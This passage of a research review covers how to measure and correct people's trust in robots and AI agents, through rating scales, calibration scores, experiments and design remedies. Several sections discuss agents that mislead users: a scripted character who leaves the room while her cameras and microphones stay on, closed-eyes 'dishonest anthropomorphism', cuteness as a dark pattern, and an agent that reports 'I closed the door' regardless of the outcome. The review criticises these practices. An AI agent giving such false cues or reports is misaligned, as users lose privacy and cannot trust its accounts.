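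In the 2018 laboratory-door experiment, Kim and colleagues asked about one ability at a time. Each question read "How confident are you that the agent was able to ...?", with the ability filled in, and participants answered on a scale from 1 ("not confident at all") to 7 ("very confident"). They completed longer questionnaires on trust and social presence only at the end of each session.

A rating given straight after a task is less likely to be mixed with impressions of later tasks. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) went further and let people rate a grasping robot whenever they liked. If a robot moves erratically and then succeeds, a single rating at the end combines reactions to both events, while a rating straight after the erratic movement shows the effect of that movement alone. The drawback is that this method misses any change of mind that participants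 don't report.

The rating should also come before the participant learns the result. Someone who has already seen the open door will report what they saw instead of judging from the agent's behaviour.

Kim and colleagues averaged the three questions on seeing, hearing and feeling the temperature into an awareness score, and the four on the door, the two messages and the recording system into an influence score. Averaging several answers tends to reduce random error, but it can also hide what people believe. A participant who rated both messages 7 and the door and recording system 1 would score 4 for influence, the same as someone who answered 4 every time. Only the individual ratings show that the first person distinguished between abilities.

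Researchers often handle such scales badly. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019, and found that only 3 had both properly designed scales and properly tested results. They recommend five to nine response options, and at least four statements for a complex attitude such as trust. They also report that one question is enough when it asks about something simple and unambiguous. A question about whether a door is shut comes close to that. Researchers have since built a public database, described in HRI Scale Database's *Need a scale for your research*, that rates published scales against 13 criteria.

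Researchers commonly calculate Cronbach's alpha, a number that rises when people's answers to different questions go up and down together, and treat 0.7 or more as acceptable. A high alpha is a good sign when the statements all describe one attitude, but when they cover separate abilities, it may mean that participants formed one impression and applied it to everything. For example, participants who know that an agent has a camera but no microphone will rate its sight high and its hearing low. A researcher who dropped the hearing question to raise alpha would discard evidence that participants' confidence was specific to each ability.

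### How other methods compare

Questionnaires on general trust cover the whole system at once. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the most widely used one, the Trust in Automation Scale. People rate its 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. In one of the paper's studies, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical app, which had performed either well or badly. Average trust was between 4.55 and 5.03 for the versions that performed well and between 2.66 and 3.38 for the others. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system.

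The scale therefore detects differences in performance, at least in written descriptions, but it doesn't show which ability people doubt. Rating twelve statements interrupts an interaction, so researchers usually save them for the end of a task or block. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-statement version for repeated use, but it still gives a single score for the system.

The Trust Perception Scale-HRI, used in the 2026 study *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, can be compared directly with a robot's record because people use it to estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. If someone answers 80% and the robot succeeded 60% of the time, the error is 20 points. The study also used a scale about feelings, such as unease at the way the robot moved, but those ratings can't be checked against the robot's success rate.

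*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers wrote their own questions in 26.5% of studies and used validated tools in 20.6%. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, surveyed self-report, behavioural and physiological measures, and advised researchers who want a short measure to take items from validated scales. That advice is hard to follow when a question is about one particular door, because no general scale mentions it. Researchers can still keep the wording fixed and change only the ability, as Kim and colleagues did.

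Cha and colleagues also asked about particular abilities by having participants watch the robot fetch a meal, then rate the statement "I believe the robot is capable of X" for 14 physical tasks and 11 social ones. The answers show how far an impression spreads to untested abilities. But the format may inflate ratings, because people tend to agree with statements researchers give them. Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% agreed when it was worded negatively.

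After a pilot study, Cha and colleagues grew wary of having people rate one robot in isolation, so they showed everyone two robots and also asked which was more capable of each task. Such comparisons pick up small differences. Doubling the robot's speed barely changed its ratings, but people chose the fast robot more often than the slow one. However, these comparisons don't show how capable people think either robot is, because someone who expects both to do the laundry badly can still pick the better one.

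Thellman and Ziemke used anticipatory looking in the hidden-ball experiments. This method asks no questions, so participants can't tailor their answers to please the researchers. However, few participants made a usable glance, and a glance to the left or right doesn't show how sure the person is.

Measuring behaviour has the advantage that people's choices can have consequences. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants solved reasoning puzzles after seeing which of four answers a robot recommended. After the robot had been right on three easy puzzles, the researchers counted how often people followed it when it was wrong. A person with no idea of the answer has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so following a robot that has been right three times is sensible even for someone with only moderate confidence in it. Counting only wrong recommendations also can't distinguish people who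 misjudge the robot from people who always follow it. In other studies, researchers count how often people take over from a robot, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021).

| Method | What it shows well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after each task | Confidence in one ability | Whether the person would act on it |
| General trust questionnaire | Overall attitude to the system | Which ability people doubt |
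| "Capable of X" statements | How far an impression spreads | Confidence in a particular attempt |
| Choice between two robots | Small differences between them | The level of confidence in either |
| Anticipatory looking | Expectations people haven't voiced | How sure each person is |
| Following, checking or overriding | Decisions with consequences | Whether confidence or something else caused them |

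### From a rating to a calibration score

A trust rating of 6 out of 7 can't be called overtrust or undertrust until it is compared with what the agent can do. Beltrão and colleagues nevertheless proposed bands for their nine-statement trust questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 2.30 or less counts as undertrust and 3.61 or more as overtrust. They describe the bands as a first guide that needs interpreting in context. But they set the limits by asking people to describe their own trust in words, without measuring how well the technology worked, so even as a guide the bands can't detect a mismatch between trust and ability. Someone who scores 3.7 for a facial recognition system falls in the overtrust band whether the system is right 99% or 60% of the time.

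According to Benk and Sokol, AI researchers typically change how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. If people rely more on the better version, their reliance has some resolution, meaning it varies with the system's ability, but it could still be too high for every version.

To measure calibration, the rating and the ability need a common scale. A simple conversion turns a rating r from 1 to 7 into a number c from 0 to 1:

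c = (r − 1) ÷ 6

A rating of 1 becomes 0, 4 becomes 0.5 and 7 becomes 1. The conversion assumes that ratings behave like probabilities, so that 7 means certainty, 4 means an even chance, and every step between them is equal. Two scores then follow:

signed gap = mean c − success rate

Brier score = mean of (c − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure

A positive gap means people were overconfident on average, and a negative gap means they were underconfident. The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to judge weather forecasts, measures how far each judgement was from what happened. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

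Suppose a user rates five tasks before learning how they turned out:

| Task | Rating | c | Outcome | (c − outcome)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The gap is 0.83 − 0.60, or +0.23, so the user was too confident. The Brier score of 0.24 is poor, because giving every task a 60% chance would have scored the same and answering 4 every time would have scored 0.25.

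The user had some sense of which tasks would fail, with an average c of 0.89 for successes and 0.75 for failures, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Subtracting 0.23 from every c would remove the gap and reduce the Brier score to 0.18.

Researchers need both the gap and the Brier score because overconfidence on one task and underconfidence on another cancel out in the gap. A user who gives a 7 to a task that fails and a 1 to a task that succeeds has a gap of 0, which looks perfect, but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

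The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a user thinks there is a 60% chance that the door is shut, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while claiming to be certain gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Lower scores are better, and the honest report always has the lowest expected score, so researchers could pay participants according to the score without encouraging them to exaggerate.

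Five tasks are too few to establish that a user overtrusts an agent. A robot that succeeds 83% of the time, as this user seems to expect, would still fail at least twice in about one of every five sets of five tasks. Estimating a success rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 90 attempts. It is therefore better to measure the robot's success rate in many separate tests than to rely only on the few attempts each participant sees.

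### Two studies in which the truth is known

Kim and colleagues did not compare their ratings with real ability, but their privacy question allows it. They asked how confident participants were that the assistant could no longer hear or see them. The hidden operator went on watching and listening, so the true value was 0 for all three versions. The calculation below is not theirs. It applies the conversion to their published averages, and the Brier scores also use the spread of the ratings:

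| Version | Average rating | c | True value | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking woman | 5.07 | 0.68 | 0 | +0.68 | 0.51 |
| Stationary woman | 3.27 | 0.38 | 0 | +0.38 | 0.23 |
| Voice only | 2.67 | 0.28 | 0 | +0.28 | 0.18 |

Read this way, the ratings mean that participants gave a 68% chance to a false statement when the character walked out of the room. They would have done better by answering 4 every time. The influence ratings convert to 0.60 for the walking woman, 0.46 for the stationary one and 0.41 for the voice, and the true value is again 0.

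Whether the gap is positive or negative depends on which statement people rate. A high rating on the privacy question means too much confidence in the agent's promise, but too little belief in its ability to listen. Reversing the privacy ratings shows that participants gave the agent a 32% chance of still sensing them when it certainly could, a gap of −0.68. A researcher who pooled the privacy and door questions without reversing one of them would count underestimates of sensing as overestimates.

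Arora, Suomalainen and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Immersive Telepresence Experience with a Virtual Body*, gave 62 people a tour of a laboratory through a headset and a live 360-degree camera, with a person as their host. Participants saw robot arms that copied their own arm movements during one half of the tour and no body during the other. After both halves, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the host could see their hands in each half. The host could not see their hands in either half, so the correct rating was 1.

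Participants were more confident about the half with the virtual arms (p < .001). The host could see their real hands throughout, because the researchers had secretly parted the curtain between them. The virtual arms appeared only in the headset, so they gave no evidence of what the host could see. They made people's ratings more accurate, but for a bad reason, and the same increase would have been a mistake if the curtain had stayed closed.

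This makes it risky to judge a cue by one situation. A cue that always raises confidence will narrow the gap when the truth is 1 and widen it when the truth is 0, so an experiment needs both cases to show whether the cue helps people tell them apart. The study also used a human host and tested what people thought a camera link transmitted, not what they thought an AI agent could sense, but its question would work equally well for an agent.

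### Why the numbers can mislead

The conversion to c may be wrong at the bottom of the scale. Someone who marks "not confident at all" that the agent has stopped listening may be certain it is still listening, or may simply have no idea. If 1 means "no idea", or a 50% chance, and 7 means certainty, the privacy averages become 0.84, 0.69 and 0.64. The walking woman still has the highest average, but the voice-only group changes from mostly sceptical to mildly convinced. Asking directly for a chance out of 100 would avoid this ambiguity.

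The steps between ratings may also be unequal. *Appraisal of Statistical Practices in HRI* points out that such responses are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Going from 6 to 7 might take someone from 95% to certainty, while going from 3 to 4 might take them from 30% to 50%. For this reason, Kim and colleagues chose statistical tests that compare ranks. Those tests can show that one version scored higher than another, but the gap and the Brier score require fixed distances between ratings. Averaging several ratings also assumes equal steps, and Kim and colleagues applied their tests to averages.

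The phrase "was able to" is also ambiguous. In English, "she was able to close the door" usually means that she closed it, but it can also mean that she could have. Kim and colleagues write that the ratings measured confidence that the agent had completed the task correctly, while their hypotheses concern its abilities. Suppose a robot closes the door on 90% of attempts but failed this time, and the user gives it a 6, which converts to 0.83. That score is slightly too low as a judgement of the robot's ability, but 0.83 too high as a judgement of this attempt. Researchers can instead ask separately how confident the user is that the agent can close the door and that the door is now closed.

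The privacy result comes from one question, put to 15 people, that asked about hearing and seeing together. Schrum and colleagues advise that each item cover only one idea. A participant who thought the woman could hear but not see through the wall had no accurate way to answer, and a rating of 4 could have meant either that belief or uncertainty.

Ratings can also reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call demand effects. The door experiment was vulnerable to these effects because participants could guess its purpose fairly easily. In the telepresence study, Arora and colleagues saved their most direct questions for the end so that they would not influence earlier answers. They also gave less weight to answers that directly compared the two halves.

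Their study also shows that a small sample can mislead. In a pilot, 18 of 20 people said that the virtual arms made them feel more present in the laboratory. In the main study, only 36 of 62 did, a majority that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the pilot happened to include unusually many people who liked the arms.

For some abilities, the true value depends on what counts as the agent. If the hidden operator counts, as the privacy calculation assumes, the agent could hear at least the participant's room, so a high rating for hearing was partly correct. If only the software counts, the agent could hear nothing. The awareness ratings therefore have no clear true value, so the calculation above leaves them out. This problem does not arise with an agent that really has a microphone and software to interpret the sound.

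People may not act as their ratings suggest. Participants in a study by Salem and colleagues rated a faulty robot as less reliable but mostly still did what it asked. According to the 2021 review of trust in human-robot interaction, people report more trust in a robot when nothing is at stake than they would show if they were really at risk. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports that the trust people express can differ from the trust they demonstrate, depending on how they interact with a system and how researchers present the risk.

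Experimenters can give participants a small stake in the robot's accuracy. When the robot in Naderi and colleagues' experiment counted bricks, participants had to use its count in a further task, so a wrong count affected their own work. At the end, the researchers also asked participants whether they would give the robot a similar job again.

A decision to check can reveal confidence more precisely if people must give up a known number of points to check. Suppose that participants in the door experiment could give up 1 point to see a live picture of the door, and would lose 5 points if it was open and they hadn't noticed. To keep as many points as possible, they should check if they think there is more than a 20% chance that the door is open, so not checking would imply a c of at least 0.8. If checking took 2 points, not checking would imply a c of at least 0.6. Varying the number of points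 from task to task would therefore narrow down each person's confidence, though the results would still depend on participants' attitudes to risk and on whether they found the points worth the trouble.

### Overestimation and underestimation as separate results

Pagliarani and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that researchers ask users to estimate a robot's limits, such as its success rate, the range of its sensors or how much contact force it will tolerate. Researchers would then subtract the value engineers have measured and report overestimates and underestimates separately. Suppose a user's confidence in a household robot is 0.83 for closing doors, where it succeeds 50% of the time, and 0.67 for switching on lamps, where it always succeeds. The gaps are +0.33 and −0.33, and their average is 0. Reporting only the average would hide that the user may rely on the robot to close doors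 it often leaves open, and may keep switching on lamps by hand when the robot could do it. Averaging across people can hide errors in the same way, when half of a group trusts a robot too much and the other half too little.

Asking people to estimate a limit in its own units, such as degrees, also removes the need to convert ratings. Pepper's camera covers about 54 degrees, so someone who thinks it covers 180 degrees is wrong by 126 degrees. A designer can act on that number more easily than on an average confidence rating of 5.73 for what Pepper can see.

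Pagliarani and colleagues propose also recording behaviour in the same sessions, such as how often people override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily or pull away from it. They consider these measures more informative than ratings but want both, because the two can conflict. Someone who rates the robot highly might still override it often out of habit or enjoyment of the task, while someone who rates it poorly might never override it because they can't reach the controls.

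Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Researchers would compare the contact force the patient expects with the measured force, and record whether the patient draws back. They would also report who the users were, how much experience those users had with the robot and how they gave their estimates. Pagliarani and colleagues would keep the results as a profile for a particular task and group of users instead of combining them into one trustworthiness score. They propose these measures as candidates that still need validating.

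The proposal also calls for repeated sessions, which means more testing of both the user and the robot. If the robot's software improves or its gripper wears out between sessions, researchers have to test it again, or they may mistake a change in the robot for a change in the user's judgement.

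## Ways to correct misplaced confidence

Once measurements show whether people expect too much or too little of an agent, a designer has to correct those expectations. Almost anything that makes a robot look clumsy will lower people's confidence in it, including their confidence in what it does well. A good remedy lowers confidence only where the agent fails, and raises it where the agent succeeds but people doubt it. Few trials have checked for both effects, and many recorded only whether people understood or liked what they saw.

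### Acting out a failure

When a robot can't lift a cup, it usually stops, and people watching can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the battery is flat or the software has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) programmed a robot to act out the attempt instead, keeping its hand on the heavy cup and raising its elbow as though straining.

The software works out a motion for each task. The hand has to stay where the task failed, so the elbow, shoulder and base make the movement that the hand can't. The software scores the movement of each part:

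score = distance the part moves × distance the hand should have moved × (cos θ)³

Here θ is the angle between the two movements. A movement in the intended direction scores highest, and one that is 45 degrees off scores about 35% as much. The software chooses a smooth motion with a high total score, and the robot performs it three times. The calculation takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could run it as soon as it got stuck.

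In the main study, 120 people in the United States watched videos of a simulated two-armed robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the acted-out attempt, and half saw the robot repeat the failing action. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the right one first, compared with 60% of the second. They also ranked five possible causes of the failure. The first group gave the correct cause an average rank of 1.98, compared with 3.02 for the second, which is about what a random ordering would produce.

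People therefore understood the failure much better. It is less clear whether they judged the robot's abilities more accurately, because Kwon and colleagues didn't ask what else it could lift. After comparing both versions, participants found the expressive robot more trustworthy and a better teammate, although both had failed. Those ratings are reasonable if participants meant that the robot was open about its limits, but mistaken if they meant that they would trust it with a heavier cup.

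The method works only when something stops the robot's hand from moving further, so it can't show that the robot failed to detect or grip a cup. It also doesn't show whether the cup is heavy or the arm is weak, which people need to know to judge whether the robot could lift a different cup. Someone has to be watching, too. If the robot got stuck at a door down the corridor, nobody would see it straining.

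### Showing the decisions that matter most

Users would often rather learn about a robot's weaknesses before it fails. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing them a few "critical states", situations in which it matters a great deal what the robot does. Software that learns by trial and error often estimates how well each possible action will turn out, so the researchers can find these situations with a simple test:

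value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

Suppose a self-driving car is on an empty motorway, where the best steering action is worth 100 points and the average action 98. The difference is only 2, so the situation isn't critical. If a car later brakes hard in front of it, the best action might be worth 90 and the average 20. That difference of 70 makes the situation critical.

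This method shows people the situations that the software rates as most important, and what the software does in them. Pagliarani and colleagues describe it as exposing people to states where a robot is likely to fail, but it does this only indirectly, because users have to spot the mistakes themselves and notice if an important situation is missing. If a household robot's examples never include a hand in a door frame, its owner should watch it around doors.

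Huang and colleagues first tested how examples affected 72 people's trust in software that played the video game Pong. People trusted the software less when an example showed it making the wrong move. Leaving out an example had no reliable effect, perhaps because omissions are hard to notice. Almost half of those who saw only correct examples still chose to take over from the software in a similar situation.

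The second study compared two versions of driving software in a simulator, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The less trained version failed in some simple situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical situations for each version, ten random ones or a minute of ordinary driving. Those who saw the critical situations chose to take control more often from the less trained version (p = .001), although their self-reported trust in the two versions didn't differ significantly. The other two groups didn't distinguish reliably between the versions.

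People who saw critical situations also took control less often overall, even from the worse version. That is an improvement only where the software would have succeeded without help. The researchers acknowledge that the method's main drawback is the effort it requires, because users must know the task well enough to recognize a wrong action. Most people could do this for closing a door but not for giving medicine.

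### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

Another approach is to interrupt people only when they seem to be relying on a machine too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began, six checkpoints in. Participants were told that people who examined the photographs themselves were right 75% of the time on average.

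The software treated a choice as overtrust if someone picked the automatic inspection when a person would have done better. If they had also done so at either of the two previous checkpoints, a prompt appeared just after the choice. Depending on the group, the prompt was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Prompt | Checkpoints inspected by hand in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
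|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

Everyone also had an on-screen indicator that always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was, but it was not enough by itself. In the group without prompts, the share of inspections done by hand rose only from 15% to 22% when the storm began, which could be due to chance. The written message worked significantly better than no prompt and better than the drone with eyes, which suggests that telling people what to reconsider helps more than an expressive face.

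The gain in correct results was not significant in a comparison of all five groups (p = .18), but it was about the size one would expect. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. If they inspected by hand at 22% of checkpoints and accepted an inspection that was right half the time at the rest, they should have been right 58% of the time. Inspecting by hand at 63% of checkpoints should have raised that to 73%. Both figures are close to the observed ones. Inspecting everything by hand would have been slower but more accurate, so some overtrust remained even with the best prompt.

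The results cover 116 of the 194 people who took part. The other 78 flew the drone off course and didn't finish in time, so the method may work differently for people who find the controls hard.

Prompts that appear only when needed also take less attention. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) notes that monitoring a constant display can add to people's workload. It also describes a later system that predicts whether someone will rely on the machine with and without a prompt, then uses those predictions to determine whether to show one.

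All such prompts depend on the software having good estimates of its own success rate and the user's. In the drone study, the researchers set the software's rate and could estimate the user's, but a household robot might have neither estimate. It would also struggle to detect overtrust, because someone who doesn't check the door may trust the robot, be busy or not care. If the software's success rate is known to be zero, as it was for the laboratory assistant's trips to the door, the software should refuse the errand instead of warning the user about it.

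### Modest looks and stated limits

Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to match a robot's looks to its role and abilities rather than make it as appealing as possible. They observe that companies now sell home robots with expressive faces, soft fabrics and carefully chosen videos, which build trust before anyone has seen what the robot can do. People with low expectations felt less disappointed in a robot pet, which supports presenting robots modestly, although later work found that low expectations helped less consistently.

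A modest look lowers confidence in everything at once, even in abilities the user already underrates. The user described earlier is 0.33 too confident that a robot will close a door, which it does half the time, and 0.33 too doubtful that it will switch on a lamp, which it always does. If a plainer body lowers both ratings by 0.20, the gaps become +0.13 and −0.53. The average size of the error is still 0.33, and the user is even less likely to let the robot work the lamps.

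An agent can state its limits specifically. "I can work every lamp, but I close the hall door only about half the time" would correct both errors if the user believed and remembered it. Results so far are mixed. A sentence about a robot's senses reliably improved predictions in only one of the three hidden-ball videos, while warnings seemed to make people less surprised when a robot dropped a meal. Pagliarani and colleagues add that how a system presents its confidence changes how people use it, so the statement needs testing. It also needs updating whenever new software or a worn motor changes the robot's success rate.

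### Showing what the agent senses

A sign that shows what a robot can see works best where the user needs the information. Wang and colleagues marked the edges of Pepper's view on the table, and these marks led to more accurate judgements than any of their other signs.

In another version, triangular panels ran from Pepper's eyes to the table to hide what the robot couldn't see. Virtual objects in the headset were semi-transparent, so participants could see tools through the panels. Four of them took the panels for beams of vision and concluded that the robot could see the tools the panels were meant to hide. The researchers suggest using rectangular blocks instead, or a headset that shows the room on a screen and can hide real objects completely.

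Judgements also took longer with the marks on the table, averaging 11.4 seconds compared with 6.6 seconds with the panels, apparently because people had to work out how the blocks related to the robot's eyes. Deeper eye sockets improved accuracy too, and people would not need a headset to see them if a manufacturer built them into the robot. But the sockets show only where the camera could see, not whether it is on.

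Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, looked for ways to show whether a robot's microphone, camera and internet connection are active. They first asked 90 people to rate 12 imaginary home assistants. People were more concerned about privacy when an assistant could move more freely and handle more. Focus groups with 22 people then came up with 86 ways to show the state of the sensors, which 1,720 people rated online. Most of the designs scored about equally well on trust, ease of understanding and other qualities, and the researchers conclude that the best choice depends on the situation.

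Such ratings show which signals people think they would understand, but not whether someone in a busy kitchen would notice a signal or interpret it correctly. A light can also mislead, because software can turn it off, by mistake or on purpose, while the camera is still recording. A closed shutter blocks the lens whatever the software does. Windl and colleagues cite earlier research in which people particularly wanted shutters in places such as bathrooms. A shutter doesn't stop a microphone, so each sensor needs its own signal.

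### Progress reports and proof of completion

When a robot works in another room, a second device can report its progress to the user. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, had 30 people ask the robot Pepper for an object such as a snack, which a mobile robot called Stretch then fetched from a different room. On one run participants simply waited, while on the other Pepper described each stage aloud and showed progress on its screen. If Stretch failed to grasp the object, Pepper told the participant and asked whether to try again. The updates came from events in Stretch's software, such as reaching a location or detecting a failure, so they reflected its real progress.

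With the robot's updates, people spent 84.6% of the time looking at things relevant to the task, compared with 15.8% without them. They rated the system with updates as more dependable, 83% preferred it, and the errand didn't take significantly longer (p = .271). The increase in attention is less impressive than it looks, because the robot's speech and progress display gave people something relevant to watch. Holding people's attention is also a drawback if they send a robot so they can do something else.

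The Stretch robot fetched objects the same way on both runs, so higher ratings of its dependability could mean that the updates corrected undertrust or that they created overtrust. Zhao and colleagues did not compare people's expectations with how often Stretch succeeded. Participants did gain some control, since they could decide whether the robot tried again, and the rating included a sense of control.

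To confirm that a task succeeded, a user needs evidence from the thing they wanted changed, because a progress report shows only which step the software has reached. Suppose a contact sensor on a door reads "closed" 99% of the time when the door is shut and 2% of the time when it is open. A "closed" reading has a likelihood ratio of about 50, so it raises a user's belief that the door is shut from 0.5 to 0.98. If an agent says "I closed the door" after every trip, whether or not the door is shut, its message leaves that belief at 0.5.

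Several of the requests in the 2018 laboratory experiment would need different proof:

| What the user asked for | Proof the agent could return | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the door | A sensor reading taken after the trip | Whether the door is locked |
| Telling someone that the user feels unwell | A reply from that person | Whether they are on their way |
| Checking whether anyone is in the lab | A photograph with the time on it | Whether anyone is outside the frame |
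| Turning off the recording | A reading from the recorder's power supply | Whether another device is recording |

A photograph can be old or show the wrong door, and an AI system can now generate a convincing fake. A photograph is better evidence if it goes from the camera to the user without passing through the language model that writes the agent's replies. Taking one also requires a camera in the room, and some users will dislike that more than a door left open.

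None of the remedies tested so far gave users a photograph or a sensor reading, so the case for such proof rests on reasoning, though the reasoning is strong. Someone who sees the true result of every trip also learns how often the robot succeeds, even though the trips happen out of sight. To avoid flooding people with evidence, a robot could send it only when the stakes are high or after a recent mistake. Naderi and colleagues found that participants became less willing to give a construction robot another job after as few as two errors. The researchers similarly propose that an error should automatically make the robot verify its work, ask a person to confirm it or switch to a safer method.

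### Supervised first sessions

Drivers of partly automated cars often learn what the car can't do when it fails during their first few drives. For robots, Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", a structured session in which new owners experience a robot's limits before using it alone.

The session would have to deliberately include failures. If a robot fails on one attempt in ten, there is a 59% chance that five ordinary attempts will all succeed and the owner will learn nothing about its weaknesses. Asking it to close a door with a chair in the way, or to fetch a cup from outside its camera's view, would reveal more in two minutes. The driving study supports this, since critical situations helped people tell the better software from the worse and random ones didn't.

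No trial has tested a full session of this kind. A brief encounter may simply make people like a robot. Pagliarani's team cites a caregiving study in which a single short interaction with a soft gripper significantly raised people's trust in robots. That is an improvement only if they had trusted robots too little. Visitors and children would miss the session, and the owner would need another one after a software update that changed what the robot could do.

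### Matching perceived abilities to real ones

Pagliarani and colleagues combine many of these remedies in a framework for robots that work around people. The robot must keep physical risk within limits, people must be able to anticipate its behaviour, and its perceived abilities must match its real ones. They call the last requirement "perceptual alignment" and divide it into two parts.

The first part, *epistemic calibration*, is whether people have accurate beliefs about what the robot can do, how reliable it is and when to use it. The second, *social-affective calibration*, is whether they feel appropriately comfortable with it and understand its social role. Separating them is useful because one can change without the other. In the 2018 experiment, a body that stood still made the assistant seem more present but didn't reliably raise confidence in its abilities. In the brick experiment,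 an apology improved people's feelings about the robot more than their beliefs about its reliability. A designer who measured only comfort would have concluded that the apology had repaired nearly all the damage.

The same feature often affects both people's comfort and their beliefs about what a robot can do. A soft body can make people comfortable and also convince them that the robot can't hurt them, although a soft robot can still press too hard if its controller fails. The researchers would therefore judge a robot's softness by how well it matches the forces the robot can produce.

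They also want manufacturers to agree on shared signals for abilities and limits, like traffic signals, so that people who learn one robot's signals can understand another's. They argue that current designs borrow signs of warmth and competence from fiction and have no common way to express a limit. The survey of privacy signals gives the proposal some support, because if most of the 86 designs work about equally well, manufacturers would lose little by agreeing on one for each sensor.

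Agreeing on a symbol for "camera off" is probably easier than making sure robots use it correctly. Drivers can rely on a red light because it means the same thing everywhere and somebody maintains it. A shared "camera off" signal would similarly need rules about what the software must do before showing it, and somebody to test whether robots comply. Manufacturers would have reasons to use signals that show a robot's limitations sparingly, because the researchers say commercial incentives reward perceived capability.

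These proposals are a framework and a research agenda, not a tested intervention. Pagliarani's team says its requirements still need validating across users, tasks and conditions, and some of its recommended remedies, including the first sessions and shared signals, have not yet been tested in trials.

### Cues that reassure without informing

Some cues make people more comfortable without giving them accurate information about the agent. When the walking woman in the 2018 experiment left the room to give participants privacy, they became fairly confident that she could no longer hear or see them, although the microphones and cameras stayed on.

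Belkaid argues for natural behaviour in *Explanation through behavior*, because people read one another's gaze, posture and gestures easily and often accurately, whereas a robot that described all its processing aloud would overload its user. Mazzola and colleagues also warn that too much transparency can overwhelm people. On this view, a character that walks out would end a conversation more smoothly than a message about microphone settings.

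There is some evidence that natural cues are easier to understand. People judged Pepper's view correctly more often when it had deeper eye sockets, which they could interpret by analogy with their own eyes, than when it had blocks beside its eyes. But the marks on the table, which have no human equivalent, worked better than both. A false cue is also more harmful when it is easy to understand, because people accept it without checking.

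Natural behaviour conveys an agent's real status only if internal processes produce the signals, a condition that Belkaid himself sets out. He describes models in which repeated failure at a task produces a state of frustration that then changes where the robot looks. In many experiments, however, a script or a hidden operator produces the behaviour, as it did for the walking woman. Her exit correctly conveyed that she would stay away until called, but participants also wrongly took it to mean that nobody was listening.

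Legal scholars and ethicists call such cues *dishonest anthropomorphism*, meaning human-like features that lead people to false conclusions about a machine, such as closed eyes on a robot that is still recording. A designer who intended only courtesy may deserve less blame, but someone who makes a private phone call near the microphone is still exposed. Some people also seem not to realise that a virtual character can't really leave. Participants were confident that the walking woman could no longer hear or see them, though the study had only 15 participants.

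Some human-like cues inform people correctly, so the criticism shouldn't cover all of them. For example, a character that walks to the lamp the user asked for accurately shows which lamp the software has selected. Each cue therefore has to be judged by the conclusion people draw from it.

That test is harder to apply to cuteness, because a cute face doesn't imply anything specific that could be false. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy. They also cite a 2019 paper by Lacey and Caudwell that describes cuteness in home robots as a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people towards choices that serve the company more than them. People may be right to feel comfortable around a small, light robot, but that comfort becomes a problem if it spreads to unrelated matters, such as who can listen to the robot's recordings.

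To help settle whether criticism of cute robots is justified, an experiment could give people either a cute or a plain version of the same robot, then compare what they believe about its recordings and how much they tell it. The criticism would be justified if people who met the cute version told it more and had less accurate beliefs, but not if they only enjoyed its company more. Mazzola's team warns that a robot's social skills can cause blind trust if nobody invests in making the robot transparent.

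Designers could make the character's exit from the room an accurate sign that the microphones and cameras are off. When the user asks for privacy, the software would disconnect them and confirm that they were off before the character left. If the disconnection failed, she would stay and explain why. She could no longer promise to return when the user shouted her name, because the microphones would be off, so the user would need a button to call her back. If a separate chip kept listening for her name, she would have to say so before leaving.

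This is even harder with a headset, which needs its cameras to keep virtual objects in place. The software could stop sending images to the AI service, and the character could say so rather than pretend to be blind. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer unless they could check, for example with a light wired directly to the microphone's power supply. The character would also have to walk back into view whenever the sensors came on again, including when someone else switched them on remotely.
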